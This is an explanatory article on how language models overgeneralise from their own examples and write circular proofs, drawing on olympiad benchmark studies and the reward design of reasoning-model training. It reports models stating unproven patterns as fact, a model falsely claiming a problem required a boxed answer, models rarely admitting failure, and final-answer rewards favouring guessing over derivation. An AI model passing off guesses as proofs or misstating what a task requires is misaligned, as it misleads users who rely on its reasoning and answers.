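# Do Language Models Understand Logic? Overgeneralisation from Their Own Examples and Circular Reasoning

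## Valid inference, arguments from examples and circular arguments

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict text. People use language models to solve mathematical problems, write proofs and check arguments, and the models do much of this in written steps that a reader can inspect. Two errors recur in those steps. In overgeneralisation, a model works out a few examples of its own, finds a pattern that they share only by coincidence, and states it as a general truth. In a circular argument, a model uses the statement it set out to prove, or something equivalent, as a premise. Some people see these errors as a sign that models only match patterns in text, while others think that models have logical principles but use them unreliably. Both the errors and the dispute concern when one statement follows from others.

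### Deduction and induction

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Classical Logic* (2000) defines an argument as valid if no interpretation makes all its premises true and its conclusion false. An interpretation fixes what the names and predicates refer to, so validity depends on an argument's form and not on its subject. "All whales are mammals, Moby Dick is a whale, so Moby Dick is a mammal" is valid, and it stays valid if invented words replace "whale" and "mammal". A valid argument may have false premises. A sound proof takes only valid steps and also starts from premises that its readers already accept, such as axioms, earlier theorems or the facts given in a problem.

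Reasoning by valid steps is deduction. Induction goes from observed cases to a general claim, and its conclusion can be false even when every observation was correct. (Mathematical induction, despite the name, is deduction. It proves that 0 has some property and that whenever a number has it, the next one does too.)

Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026), in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, think it is too crude to say, as textbooks often do, that deduction yields nothing new because the premises already contain the conclusion. Before Andrew Wiles published his proof in 1995, mathematicians only suspected that Fermat's last theorem was true, even though on the usual view it had always followed from the axioms. His proof gave them a justification for believing it. A circular argument provides no such justification, even when every step is valid.

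One counterexample disproves a general claim, but confirming examples don't prove it unless they cover every case. Take the claim that every positive whole number divisible by both 4 and 6 is divisible by 24. Somebody testing it might multiply 4 by 6 to get 24, then try 48, 72, 96 and 120, and find that it holds each time. The claim is still false, because 12 is divisible by 4 and by 6 but not by 24. This one counterexample is enough because a general claim implies each of its instances, so it cannot be true if one of them is false. Inferring the claim from the five confirming examples is invalid, since an argument is invalid if its premises can be true while its conclusion is false. Adding more examples doesn't make the argument valid as long as some cases remain unexamined.

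If there are finitely many cases, checking all of them proves a general claim. A single example proves a claim of existence, such as "some number is divisible by 4 and 6 but not by 24".

### When one case can stand for all

Mathematicians usually prove a claim about infinitely many numbers by reasoning about just one. The Open Logic Project's *Chapter 36 Basic rules for FOL*, part of a textbook on first-order logic (the logic of "all" and "some"), explains that a rule requiring a separate proof for every individual would be useless, because the proofs would never end.

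Logicians instead use universal generalisation, which allows us to infer "for all x, P(x)" from P(c) if the argument assumed nothing special about c. More exactly, if P(c) follows from a set of premises Γ, then "for all x, P(x)" also follows from Γ, provided that the name c does not occur in Γ or remain in the formula P(x) after x replaces it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy connects the rule to the phrase "let n be a natural number". A mathematician who begins this way shows that n has a certain property, using only the fact that n is a natural number, and concludes that all natural numbers have it. The condition makes n arbitrary, meaning that the same argument would work for any other natural number.

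The textbook's example of a bad argument starts from the premise "Everyone loves Kylie Minogue". It follows that Kylie Minogue loves Kylie Minogue, but not that everyone loves themselves. The rule would allow the second conclusion only if she were an arbitrary person, and she is not, because the premise mentions her by name.

A single violation of the condition can undermine a whole theory. In their lecture slides *FOL*, Basin, Wolff and Smaus assume that x = 0, then deliberately break the condition by generalising to "everything equals 0". Every later step is legitimate. They discharge the assumption by turning it into an if-clause, which gives "if x = 0, then everything equals 0". This statement no longer rests on any assumption about x, so they can generalise over x and then put 0 in place of x to get "if 0 = 0, then everything equals 0". Since 0 does equal 0, it follows that everything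 equals 0.

We also discharge assumptions to prove restricted claims. To show that the square of every even number is even, we assume that n is even, derive that n² is even, discharge the assumption to get "if n is even, then n² is even", and only then generalise to every n. A proof may therefore make assumptions about its chosen case, provided they are discharged before generalising.

The claim about 4, 6 and 24 goes wrong at this point. Written as a proof, the tester's reasoning is "Let n = 24k for some whole number k. Then n is divisible by 4, 6 and 24. Therefore every number divisible by 4 and 6 is divisible by 24." The first two sentences are fine, but the third generalises to all common multiples of 4 and 6 from an n that was assumed to be a multiple of 24. It follows only that every multiple of 24 is divisible by 4, 6 and 24.

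Self-constructed examples carry a particular danger because the method of constructing them can build in the property that the reasoner then mistakes for a discovery. The common multiples of 4 and 6 are the multiples of 12, and half of those are counterexamples to the claim, so five drawn at random would all confirm it only about once in 32 tries. Examples constructed by multiplying 4 by 6 and taking multiples of the result confirm it every time.

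An argument worked out on a specific number, such as 24, can still be general if it uses only properties that 24 shares with all the other numbers the conclusion covers. Using a specific number therefore doesn't by itself make an argument invalid.

### The graph of a proof

*DAG-Math* (Zhang, Kuzborskij and colleagues, 2026) represents a piece of mathematical working as a graph. Each node is a conclusion, with arrows coming in from the earlier statements it depends on. In one example, the task is to count the integers k between −300 and 300 for which the equation 2 log(x − 1) = log k has exactly one real solution x. The equation, the range of k and the requirement of exactly one solution are given, so their nodes have no incoming arrows. Logarithms need positive arguments, so the equation implies x > 1 and k > 0. It also implies (x − 1)² = k, which gives x = 1 ± √k. Because x must exceed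 1, only 1 + √k is a solution. Every k from 1 to 300 therefore qualifies, so the answer is 300. A reasoner who forgets that x > 1 keeps both roots, concludes that there are always two solutions, and answers 0.

Zhang and colleagues assume that such a graph is acyclic, meaning that no step depends on its own output, directly or through other steps. A sound proof can be written as numbered lines, each either given or inferred from lines above it, so every arrow runs from a lower number to a higher one. A path that returned to its starting point would need at least one arrow from a higher number to a lower one, so the graph of a sound proof has no such path.

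A cycle does damage even when every step in it is valid. Consider "7 is even, because 8 is odd" and "8 is odd, because 7 is even". Each inference is good arithmetic, in that if the one statement were true the other would be as well. Both are false. Valid steps carry truth forward from statements that already have support, and a closed cycle contains no such statement. (If something outside the cycle does support one of its members, the arrow leading back to that member is superfluous, and removing it leaves an ordinary proof.)

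A proof's graph can be free of cycles even if the author has included the conclusion among the premises. Whoever checks the proof therefore also has to check whether the author was entitled to assume each starting node.

### Circular arguments, revisiting and loops

The word "circular" covers three different things in writing about language models, and they differ in how much harm they do.

A circular argument uses its conclusion, or something equivalent, as a premise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* takes an example from the nineteenth-century logician Richard Whately: unlimited freedom of speech is good for the state because letting people express themselves without restriction serves the community's interest. The premise restates the conclusion in different words. A circular argument can also involve more than one inference, as when belief in the Bible rests on its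 being the word of God, and belief in God rests on the Bible. In mathematics, a proof that √2 is irrational is circular if it assumes that no fraction has 2 as its square, because that is what the irrationality of √2 means.

Circular arguments can be valid. Classical logic includes a rule by which each premise follows from itself, and the Fallacy Files' *Begging the Question* holds that every circular argument is valid for that reason. The entry on fallacies accordingly classes the fault as epistemic, not logical, because the argument gives no reason to believe the conclusion to anyone who did not already believe it. Aristotle ruled out circular arguments by definition, since he required the conclusion of a deduction to differ from its premises. Checking each step of a language model's argument for validity will therefore not catch circularity. The checker also needs to know what the model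 was supposed to prove, and from what premises.

Not every ring of statements is a circular argument. Mathematicians often show that three statements A, B and C are equivalent by proving that A implies B, B implies C and C implies A. The Fallacy Files points out that nothing is wrong with this. The nodes of the proof graph here are the three implications, each proved separately, and the proof does not assert A, B or C.

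Revisiting means returning to an expression already reached, as in the chain a = b = a = c. If each equality holds, a = c follows, and deleting the detour through b gives the same result in one step. The detour is unnecessary but does not by itself make the proof invalid. Although the expression a recurs, the reasoning is not circular, because the chain establishes a = b, then a = a, then a = c, and none of these statements depends on a later one. Arkoudas and Batzoglou found that models wrote chains of this sort when asked to fill gaps in equational proofs.

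A model is in a loop when it keeps repeating itself and never reaches a conclusion. *Circular Reasoning* (Duan, Pang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes numerical loops, which repeat the same digits, from statement loops, which repeat sentences. It contrasts both with normal backtracking, in which a model drops one approach and tries another. In a loop, text that has already appeared causes its own reappearance to become more likely, whether or not anything follows from it. This differs from the fallacy of circular argument, although the paper's title and its description of the repeated text as "a logical premise for its own recurrence" could suggest otherwise. A loop cannot be assessed for validity because it contains no finished argument.

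### How language models produce their reasoning

A language model produces its output one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The network takes in all the text so far and computes a probability for every possible next token. A program picks one according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again. This procedure includes no separate check that a sentence follows logically from the ones before it. If the output is valid reasoning, that is because the trained network makes valid continuations probable.

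A chain of thought is the reasoning that a model writes before its answer. Early versions relied on prompting. Users showed the model worked examples or added "Let's think step by step", and accuracy on hard problems rose. The model computes everything that follows from text that includes this reasoning. This helps with long calculations because the intermediate results stay available. It also means that once the model has written a false generalisation, it is as available to later steps as any true premise.

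Reasoning models are language models that developers have trained further, mostly by reinforcement learning, to write long chains of thought. Reinforcement learning adjusts a system according to a numerical reward for what it does. The Chinese company DeepSeek described one method in detail in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The company started with a model that had only learned to predict text, gave it questions with known answers, and used a template to tell it to write its reasoning before its answer. The model wrote 16 responses to each question. A program then rewarded each response for a correct answer and for keeping to the format, without assessing the reasoning itself. In mathematics, a response was correct if its final answer matched the known one, and in programming, it was correct if the code passed a set of tests.

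Each of the 16 responses then gets an advantage, equal to its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose that all 16 keep to the format, and that the 4 with the right answer get a reward of 1 and the other 12 get 0. The average is 0.25, so the 4 correct responses each get an advantage of about 1.7 and the others about −0.6. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more probable and the rest less probable, with a limit on how much a single update can change the network. On the 2024 AIME, an American school competition with numerical answers, accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. The responses also grew longer and began to include checks, reconsiderations and alternative approaches, none of which the researchers had taught the model to write. This version was called R1-Zero. The finished R1 went through further stages,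 some with other kinds of reward.

With a final-answer reward, every step in a response gets the same advantage, so training reinforces a bad step as much as the good ones if the answer is right. Suppose a model is asked for the largest number below 100 divisible by both 4 and 6. If it wrongly generalises that such numbers are the multiples of 24, it answers 96, which is correct. If the question had said "below 90", the same mistake would have given 72 instead of 84, and the model would have received no reward. Whether training discourages the false rule therefore depends on which questions the model is trained on.

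Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, name two basic limits of judging a model by its final answer. A model can get the right answer through flawed logic or lucky errors, and many proof problems have no final answer to compare, because the task already states the conclusion and asks for the derivation. The second limit is more serious for circular arguments, because a model asked to prove a statement can always end on the right line by assuming that statement along the way.

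*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a grading program may also reject a correct solution because the model wrote the answer in an unexpected form, so modern systems often add symbolic simplification to plain matching. The book lists process rewards, which score the intermediate steps, among the alternatives. Shao and colleagues trained a second model to grade entire proofs, giving 1 to a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 to one with minor gaps and 0 to one with a fatal flaw. Such a grader can be wrong too, and DeepSeek's researchers had avoided neural graders when training R1-Zero because models learn to exploit their weaknesses. Formal proofs avoid this problem. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) describes training in which a model writes its proof in a language such as Lean and a computer checks every step, though somebody must first translate the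 problem into that language.

### Tests for understanding a logical principle

People who ask whether a model understands a principle, for instance the condition on universal generalisation, look for different things:

- Applying it to new content. The tester keeps the logical form of a problem and changes the subject, or removes the subject altogether. Arkoudas and Batzoglou write their problems in uninterpreted symbols, so that knowledge of the world cannot supply the answer.
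- Explaining it. The model has to state the principle, or justify a verdict that depends on it. When models check equational proofs, Arkoudas and Batzoglou score them at three levels of strictness: for the bare verdict, for a verdict with a full account of why each step of a correct proof works, and for all of that plus an exact diagnosis of the first error in an incorrect proof.
- Spotting violations. The model has to reject steps that break the principle, including steps of its own. Arkoudas and Batzoglou compare the inferences in a model's proofs with its judgments of the same inferences in isolation, and call the agreement between them epistemic stability.
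- Having an internal mechanism that implements it. Researchers look inside the network for a computation that corresponds to the principle. They may change the numbers that pass between its layers and see whether the conclusion changes as the principle would predict.

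## General conclusions drawn from the model's own examples

A model that overgeneralises usually starts sensibly. When a question is about every whole number n, the model works out the answer for n = 1, 2 and 3 and looks for a pattern, as mathematicians do when they want an idea of what might be true. The model makes an error when it states the pattern as a fact and uses it as a premise.

### A pattern that fails at the sixth case

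Straight chords joining every pair of n points on a circle divide its inside into regions. If no three chords cross at the same point inside the circle, then one, two, three, four and five points give 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 regions, and six points give 31. The doubling in the first five cases suggests the formula 2^(n−1), which fails for six points because it gives 32.

The true formula comes from drawing the chords one at a time. If a new chord crosses m of the earlier ones, the crossings divide it into m + 1 pieces, and each piece splits one region in two. So each chord adds one region, plus one more for each earlier chord it crosses. The total number of regions is 1 for the undivided disc, plus the number of chords, plus the number of crossings.

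Write C(n,k) for the number of ways to choose k things from n. There are C(n,2) chords, one for each pair of points. There are C(n,4) crossings, because any four points on the circle form a quadrilateral whose two diagonals cross once. The number of regions is therefore

C(n,4) + C(n,2) + 1,

which for six points is 15 + 15 + 1 = 31. For ten points it is 256, half of what the doubling rule predicts.

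The true count equals C(n−1,0) + C(n−1,1) + C(n−1,2) + C(n−1,3) + C(n−1,4), while 2^(n−1) is the sum of C(n−1,k) over every k. The two formulas agree up to five points because the extra terms are all zero when n−1 is less than 5. At n = 6 the first extra term, C(5,5), is 1, so the formulas differ. Since both fit the first five cases exactly, rechecking those cases can't show which one is right.

Suppose a model accepts the doubling rule and then proves from it that two or more points always give an even number of regions. This conclusion follows from the rule's formula, 2^(n−1), but is false for six points. Someone who checks only the steps after the rule will find no error.

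The doubling rule would have been harmless as a conjecture. It predicts 32 regions for six points, and drawing that case would have shown the prediction to be false.

### One case with an accidental property

A model can also overgeneralise from a single case if that case has a property that the problem does not specify. For example, a model might test the claim that in every triangle ABC, the altitude from A (the line through A at right angles to BC) meets BC at its midpoint. It might put B at (−1, 0), C at (1, 0) and A at (0, 2). The altitude then meets BC at (0, 0), which is the midpoint.

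The choice of positions for B and C loses no generality, because any triangle can be moved, turned and scaled to put two corners at those points without changing whether a line bisects a side. The error comes from the position of A, which makes AB and AC equal and the triangle therefore isosceles. If A is at (p, q) instead, the altitude meets BC at (p, 0), which is the midpoint only when p = 0. A model that always puts A above the middle of BC will find that the false claim holds at every height it tries.

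This happened in *Proof or Bluff* (Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025), which tested 11 reasoning models on the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), a proof competition for the strongest American school students. The researchers tested the first models within hours of the problems' release and added five others, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, after the first round of marking. Each model attempted each problem four times. The researchers told the models to show every step of the proof and warned that stating the result was not enough. The four markers were former members of national olympiad teams or finalists in the selection for them. Two of them marked each solution out of 7, for a maximum of 42 across the six problems.

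The second problem concerns a polynomial P of degree n with real coefficients, a non-zero constant term and no repeated roots. For some k smaller than n, every polynomial of degree k that divides P has at least one zero coefficient. The task is to prove that P has a non-real root.

Google's Flash-Thinking model argued by contradiction. It reasonably began by supposing that all the roots were real, then wrote "let us choose specific real roots" and took 1, 2, …, n. The product (x − 1)(x − 2)…(x − k) divides this P and has only positive roots, so its coefficients alternate in sign and none of them is zero. That contradicts the problem's condition on P, so the model concluded that no P of the kind described can have only real roots.

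The model had shown this only for polynomials with the roots 1 to n, which are all positive. The problem supplies P, so the solver can't choose its roots. If P has the roots 1, −1 and 2, and k is 2, the factors for 1 and −1 multiply to x² − 1, which has no x term. The factors for 1 and 2 multiply to x² − 3x + 2, which has no zero coefficient, so the theorem still holds for this P. But a proof has to explain why a suitable choice of k roots always exists, and the model's example made that explanation look unnecessary.

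Anthropic's Claude 3.7 attempted the same problem without picking particular numbers, but still overgeneralised. It fixed k − 1 of the roots and looked for one more, from at least two remaining candidates, that would leave every coefficient non-zero. It supposed that both candidates made the same coefficient zero, and derived that a certain expression in the fixed roots would also be zero. It then wrote that "continuing this logic" would make all such expressions zero, which is impossible, and concluded that one of the candidates must work. Petrov and colleagues point out that it had generalised from an argument about one coefficient to all of them.

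The gap is real, because the two candidates can fail at different coefficients. Let P have the roots 1, 2, −3 and −2/3, let k be 3, and fix the roots 1 and 2. Adding −3 gives x³ − 7x + 6, which has no x² term. Adding −2/3 gives x³ − (7/3)x² + 4/3, which has no x term. Neither candidate works, although Claude's argument says that one of them must. (The roots 1, −3 and −2/3 do work together, so again the theorem itself is safe.)

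No model averaged more than 0.5 out of 7 on this problem. Over the whole exam, the May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1 did best with 12.6 out of 42, followed by Gemini 2.5 Pro with 10.3, o3 with 9.1 and o4-mini with 8.0. The other seven models scored between 0.9 and 2.0. These results for models from early and mid-2025 are weak evidence of what later models can prove.

Petrov and colleagues report that strong models of the time "frequently" extended patterns from small numerical cases to larger ones they had not tested, even when told to prove everything. They give no count. The markers sorted the first error in each solution into four groups (logic, unproven assumptions, a wrong overall strategy, and algebra or arithmetic), and faulty logic was the most common. Overgeneralisation had no group of its own, and Claude's generalisation from one coefficient to all of them appears under logic, so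 the groups don't show how often the error occurred either.

### Right answers from a few cases

The circle problem is unusual because its obvious pattern is wrong. In many competition problems, a model that generalises from the obvious pattern gets the correct answer without having any reason to be sure of it.

For example, the fifth USAMO problem asks for all positive whole numbers k such that the sum of C(n,i)^k, over i from 0 to n, is divisible by n + 1 for every positive n. For n = 2 the sum is 1 + 2^k + 1, which is divisible by 3 exactly when k is even, so this one case is enough to rule out every odd k. A solver who then guesses that every even k works will be right, but the hard part is proving it for every n. The models almost never managed this, and their average marks on the problem ranged from 0 to 0.3 out of 7.

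Arithmetic errors can also make tests of small cases misleading. The original DeepSeek-R1 found that k = 4 passed for every n up to 6, then checked n = 7. It computed the sum as 1,894,391, which is not divisible by 8, and rejected k = 4. The correct sum is 3,395,016, which is divisible by 8, so n = 7 was not a counterexample.

*Brains vs. Bytes* (Mahdavi, Daliri and colleagues, 2025) studied this gap between answers and proofs. It drew on 455 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad shortlists for 2009 to 2023. Seven evaluators, who were olympiad medallists or had advanced training in mathematics or computer science, assessed solutions from five reasoning models of late 2024 and early 2025. They labelled the fallacies in each faulty solution, and one label, "proof by example", was for general conclusions based on a limited number of instances.

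A model generalised from its own examples in a problem about a labyrinth of n infinite straight walls, with no two parallel and no three meeting at a point. Merlin paints one side of each wall red and the other blue. Each crossing of two walls has four corners, and a door joins the two opposite corners where a red side meets a blue one. Morgana then places knights, who can walk through doors but not through walls. The task is to find the largest number of knights she can be sure of placing, however Merlin paints the walls, so that no two can ever meet. The model found that the answer was 2 for one wall, 3 for two walls and 4 for three. Under the heading "Generalizing the Pattern", it then gave n + 1 as the answer for n walls, and its solution ended there.

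The answer is right, and the missing proof is fairly short. By the same counting as for the chords, n walls make 1 + n + C(n,2) regions, and there are C(n,2) doors, one for each crossing. Each door can join at most two groups of regions, so at least n + 1 groups remain, and Morgana can put a knight in each.

It remains to show that Merlin can limit her to that number. If the plane is turned so that no wall is vertical, he can paint the upper side of every wall red. Every door then leads from the region on the left of its crossing to the region on the right. A region has at most one rightmost corner, so at most one door leads out of it to the right. A closed circuit would have as many doors as regions, so each region in it would have exactly one door to the right within the circuit. Somebody walking round it would then keep moving right and never get back to the start. So there is no circuit,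 each door joins two groups that were separate before, and exactly n + 1 groups remain.

Mahdavi and colleagues label a closely related mistake separately, as "solution by trial and error". Asked for all functions f from whole numbers to whole numbers with f(2a) + 2f(b) = f(f(a + b)), a model tried functions of the form f(n) = kn + c. It found that f(n) = 0 and f(n) = 2n + c, for any c, are solutions. It then dismissed all other functions on the grounds that the conditions would be "difficult to satisfy". Its examples prove that these functions are solutions, but showing that there are no others requires an argument that covers every function.

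Here too the answer is correct, and two substitutions would have completed the argument. Putting a = 0 and b = m + 1 gives f(0) + 2f(m + 1) = f(f(m + 1)). Putting a = 1 and b = m gives f(2) + 2f(m) = f(f(m + 1)). The right-hand sides are equal, so f(m + 1) − f(m) has the same value for every m, and f must have the form the model assumed.

The evaluators' results show the size of the gap between right answers and sound solutions. The last two columns cover only the problems that ask for a final answer.

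| Model | Fully correct solutions, all problems | Right final answers | Right answers with a fully correct solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.8% | 63.2% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 0% | 43.8% | 0% |
| o1 | 1.9% | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| o1-mini | 0% | 35.0% | 0% |
| o3-mini | 3.3% | 48.3% | 14.3% |

Mahdavi and colleagues publish percentages without counts, and the counts are probably small. DeepSeek's and o1's shares of fully correct solutions cannot come from 455 solutions each, but they would fit about 100. o1's final-answer figures would fit 8 right answers out of 26, one of them with a correct solution. The zeros in the last column could therefore easily have been counts of one or two. Still, five models got between 31% and 63% of the answers right but could hardly ever justify them, and a few correct solutions more or less would not change that.

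Proof by example and trial and error made up a larger share of the fallacies on problems with a final answer than on pure proof problems. Proof by example was also more common in algebra, combinatorics and number theory than in geometry. Mahdavi and colleagues attribute the second difference to the form of the problems. Many statements outside geometry are about every x in some range, and a model can easily try a few values.

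The gap between answers and proofs was smaller for some models released later in 2025, at least on easier problems. Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025), in *The Open Proof Corpus*, had 13 judges with olympiad experience mark 5,062 proofs by six models, and the judges accepted 43% of them. For one part of the corpus, the researchers took problems from competitions that ask only for an answer and had the judges mark the reasoning in the solutions that got the answer right. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell by only about 8 percentage points when a valid proof was required as well as a right answer. o3's score fell by almost 30 points, to 59.5%, although the two models had done about equally well on answers alone. Two models can therefore score about the same on answers but differ greatly in how often their arguments are sound.

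*The Mathematician's Assistant* (Henkel, 2025) describes overgeneralisation as a frequent error in the corpus, in which a model verifies a statement in a specific or simplified case and concludes that it holds in general.

### How common the error is

*Mathematical Proof as a Litmus Test* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) counts overgeneralised proofs. Its RFMDataset contains 200 proof problems: 52 at middle-school level, 88 at high-school level and 60 at undergraduate level. Ten models from 2024 and 2025 each wrote one proof per problem. One of the ten, an early version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, also judged whether each proof was correct and which of ten types of error it contained. The researchers later repeated the judging with GPT-5. The table gives the share of incorrect proofs with each type of error, averaged over the ten models. One proof can contain several types, so the columns add up to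 more than 100%.

| Error | What the proof does | Gemini as judge | GPT-5 as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete proof | Omits an essential part | 54% | 74% |
| Logic violation | Breaks a rule of logic or algebra | 44% | 48% |
| Vague argument | Relies on intuition or on the word "obvious" | 32% | 64% |
| Hidden assumption | Uses a theorem without establishing its conditions | 28% | 65% |
| Invalid construction | Presents an object that cannot exist or lacks a required property | 8% | 15% |
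| Overgeneralisation | Draws a universal conclusion from a few cases | 7% | 16% |
| Boundary neglect | Ignores end points or extreme cases | 7% | 13% |
| Circular reasoning | Uses the conclusion as a premise | 5% | 3% |
| Transformation error | Proves a different or weaker statement | 3% | 11% |
| Wrong division | Splits the problem into cases that overlap or leave gaps | 1% | 4% |

(Errors outside the ten types appeared in 13% and 11% of incorrect proofs.)

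By either count, overgeneralisation was much less common than incomplete proofs and plain violations of logic. Its share varied little with difficulty. With Gemini as judge, it was 5% on the easiest of four levels and 7% on the hardest.

The exact percentage is less reliable. Gemini found overgeneralisation in 0% and 1% of the incorrect proofs by two versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of which was the judge itself. When GPT-5 was the judge, the figures were 19% and 18%. Guo and colleagues compared Gemini's verdicts with human labels on 240 proofs and found close agreement, with a correlation of 0.88, where 1 is perfect. But the human labels recorded only whether a proof passed or failed, and nobody checked whether Gemini had named the right error.

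The types also overlap. A proof that draws a general conclusion from only three cases is overgeneralised, but it also omits an essential part and may well include a claim that the rest is obvious. A judge could mark any or all of these errors.

One proof in the dataset shows how a model can use examples within what looks like a proper induction. The problem concerns increasing sequences of n whole numbers, with n at least 3. A pair of terms is called interesting if some other pair is exactly twice as far apart, and the task is to prove that a sequence has at most (n² − 3n + 4)/2 interesting pairs. The January 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1 looked at the sequences 1, 2, 3, then 0, 1, 2, 4, then 0, 1, 2, 4, 8, which have 2, 4 and 7 interesting pairs, the maximum in each case. For the inductive step, the model asserted that adding a term to a sequence of k terms creates at most k − 1 new interesting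 pairs, and cited sequences that keep doubling.

These examples prove that a sequence can reach the limit, but the problem asks only for a proof that no sequence exceeds it, which they don't provide. They also don't support the model's account of the inductive step, which counts only pairs that include the new term. When 0, 1, 2 becomes 0, 1, 2, 4, the number of interesting pairs rises by two. One is the new pair (2, 4), and the other is the old pair (0, 2), which becomes interesting because 0 and 4 are twice as far apart as 0 and 2. A proof would need to bound how many old pairs a new term can affect, and the model never mentions old pairs.

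Guo and colleagues compared the length of the working with the share of correct proofs in nine areas of mathematics, for four models whose chains of thought were public. They found no clear relationship, and longer working often went with lower accuracy. Claude 3.7 wrote about 5,400 tokens on average for both algebra and calculus problems, but proved 42% of the algebra problems and 6% of the calculus problems. On trigonometry it wrote about 16,300 tokens and proved 8%. This doesn't show that length causes failure, because a model may write more when a problem is harder for it. Guo and colleagues suggest that errors may accumulate over a long chain. A false generalisation near the start could have this effect, since everything after it may depend on it.

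### Whether final-answer rewards teach the habit

Many reasoning models learned mathematics from a final-answer reward, which they receive for any response with the right answer, however they reached it. If patterns in small cases usually hold in general in the training problems, this reward reinforces generalising from small cases.

Suppose a model writes 16 responses to a problem during training. In 8 of them it works out small cases and guesses the rule, and in the other 8 it attempts a full derivation. Guessing gives the right answer 6 times, but the derivations do so only 4 times because they are harder to finish. With a reward of 1 for each right answer, the average reward is 10/16, or 0.625.

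DeepSeek's method for R1 then gives each right answer an advantage of about +0.77 and each wrong one about −1.29. The guessing responses average +0.26 and the derivations −0.26, so training makes guessing more likely and derivation less likely.

Suppose instead that a grader rewards only correct proofs. All 8 guesses get 0, and the 4 successful derivations get 1. After the rewards are normalised, the derivations average +0.58 and the guesses −0.58, so the same 16 responses now push the model toward deriving answers rather than guessing them.

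A model can do better still under a final-answer reward by attempting a derivation and guessing if it gets stuck. If derivations succeed half the time and guesses three quarters of the time, and the two are independent, it will be right in 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.75 = 87.5% of cases. The reward therefore doesn't discourage proof, but it gives the model no reason to admit that it guessed, since a response that admits failure and gives no answer scores zero. Even if a wrong answer lost a point and an admission of failure scored zero, guessing would score higher on average whenever it was right more than half the time.

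Whether training favours guessing or derivation depends on the problems used. Suppose that guessing from small cases is always right when they show a true pattern and always wrong when they mislead, as in the circle problem, while derivation is right half the time on both kinds of problem. Guessing then earns more reward than derivation when fewer than half of the problems are misleading. Small cases are unlikely to mislead more often than that in competition problems with tidy answers.

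Some evidence fits this explanation. Petrov and colleagues found that models put a final answer in a box, as training had required, even when the task was to prove something. In one attempt at the fifth USAMO problem, Alibaba's QwQ model gave the answer as all even numbers. It then wrote that the problem "requires a boxed answer", which was false, and that the smallest solution was probably wanted, so it boxed the number 2. Habits from answer-based training can evidently carry over to proofs, although this habit is different from overgeneralising.

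Models' outputs also rarely acknowledge failure, which fits this pattern. Among more than 1,700 incorrect solutions in the Open Proof Corpus, Dekoninck and colleagues found only 114 that included a statement that the model could not solve the problem, and o3 produced 109 of those.

Mahdavi and colleagues found that proof by example is more common on problems with a final answer. The wording of the problems explains this more simply than final-answer rewards do. Being asked to "find k" encourages a search for a pattern, whereas "prove that k is even" already gives the pattern. The difference could therefore appear in a model that had never received a final-answer reward. (Mahdavi and colleagues conjecture that such rewards cause a different error, the invention of false theorems.) Models may also have picked up the habit from human writing, since many textbook passages and forum posts list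 a few cases and then state the rule, with the proof given elsewhere or not at all.

An experiment from before the current reasoning models gives more direct evidence that the kind of feedback matters. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared training on final answers with training on individual steps, using school word problems. Feedback on answers alone produced about as few wrong answers as feedback on steps, with less labelling. Getting the steps right, however, required either feedback on the steps or a learned reward model that imitated such feedback. Among solutions with right answers, the rate of reasoning errors fell to 3.4%, from 14.0% in the best earlier work. School word problems rarely call for a general rule, so the experiment does not show whether feedback on steps would reduce overgeneralisation.

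A direct test would be to train two copies of one base model on the same problems, rewarding one for right answers and the other for correct proofs. Researchers would then give both copies new problems, some with patterns that hold and some with patterns that break after a few cases, and count how often each copy states an unproved pattern as fact. If rewarding right answers causes the habit, the copy trained that way should do this more often. Testing the base model before any reinforcement learning would show how much of the habit was already there.

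The toy calculation also predicts that adding problems with misleading patterns to the training set should make the model overgeneralise less, even if the reward still checks only the answer. Researchers could separate the effect of training from the effect of the question by posing each test problem in two forms, "find the value" and "prove that this is the value". If a model overgeneralises only when it has to find the value, the wording explains more of the behaviour than the reward does.

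## Proofs that assume their conclusion

A model that can't solve a "find the value" problem can guess the answer from small cases. A proof problem has no answer to guess, but a model that gets stuck can still use the statement it is supposed to prove as a step in its argument.

The simplest way to assume the conclusion is to restate it in other words. Suppose a model is asked to prove that there are infinitely many primes, and it writes: "Assume there is a largest prime p. Every number has a prime above it, so there is a prime larger than p, which is a contradiction." This has the form of a proof by contradiction, but it is circular, because "every number has a prime above it" is another way of saying that there are infinitely many primes.

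A proof can also cite a theorem that depends on the statement being proved. Calculus students often use l'Hôpital's rule to prove that (sin x)/x approaches 1 as x approaches 0. The rule lets them replace the top and bottom of the fraction with their derivatives, cos x and 1, and cos 0 is 1. But the derivative of sine at 0 is, by definition, the limit of (sin h)/h as h approaches 0, which is the limit they set out to find. The written proof doesn't show this circularity, because the step that relies on the limit is in the textbook's proof that the derivative of sine is cosine.

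A proof can also assert its goal after a calculation that gets nowhere. Suppose the task is to prove that S, the sum of the first n odd numbers, equals n². Each odd number has the form 2k − 1, so S = 2T − n, where T = 1 + 2 + … + n. A solver who rearranges this to T = (S + n)/2 and substitutes it back gets S = S. Every line is true, but the calculation has returned to its start. If the solver then writes "hence S = n²", they have asserted the goal without proving it.

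### Whether a proof may assume the shortest path

Guo and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a middle-school problem: prove that AB + BC > AC in any triangle ABC. The model started from the principle that a straight line is the shortest path between two points. AC is therefore the shortest path from A to C, so any other route, including the one through B, must be longer. The judge, also Gemini 2.5 Pro, classed the proof as circular on the grounds that the principle is itself often a theorem, or a consequence of the triangle inequality.

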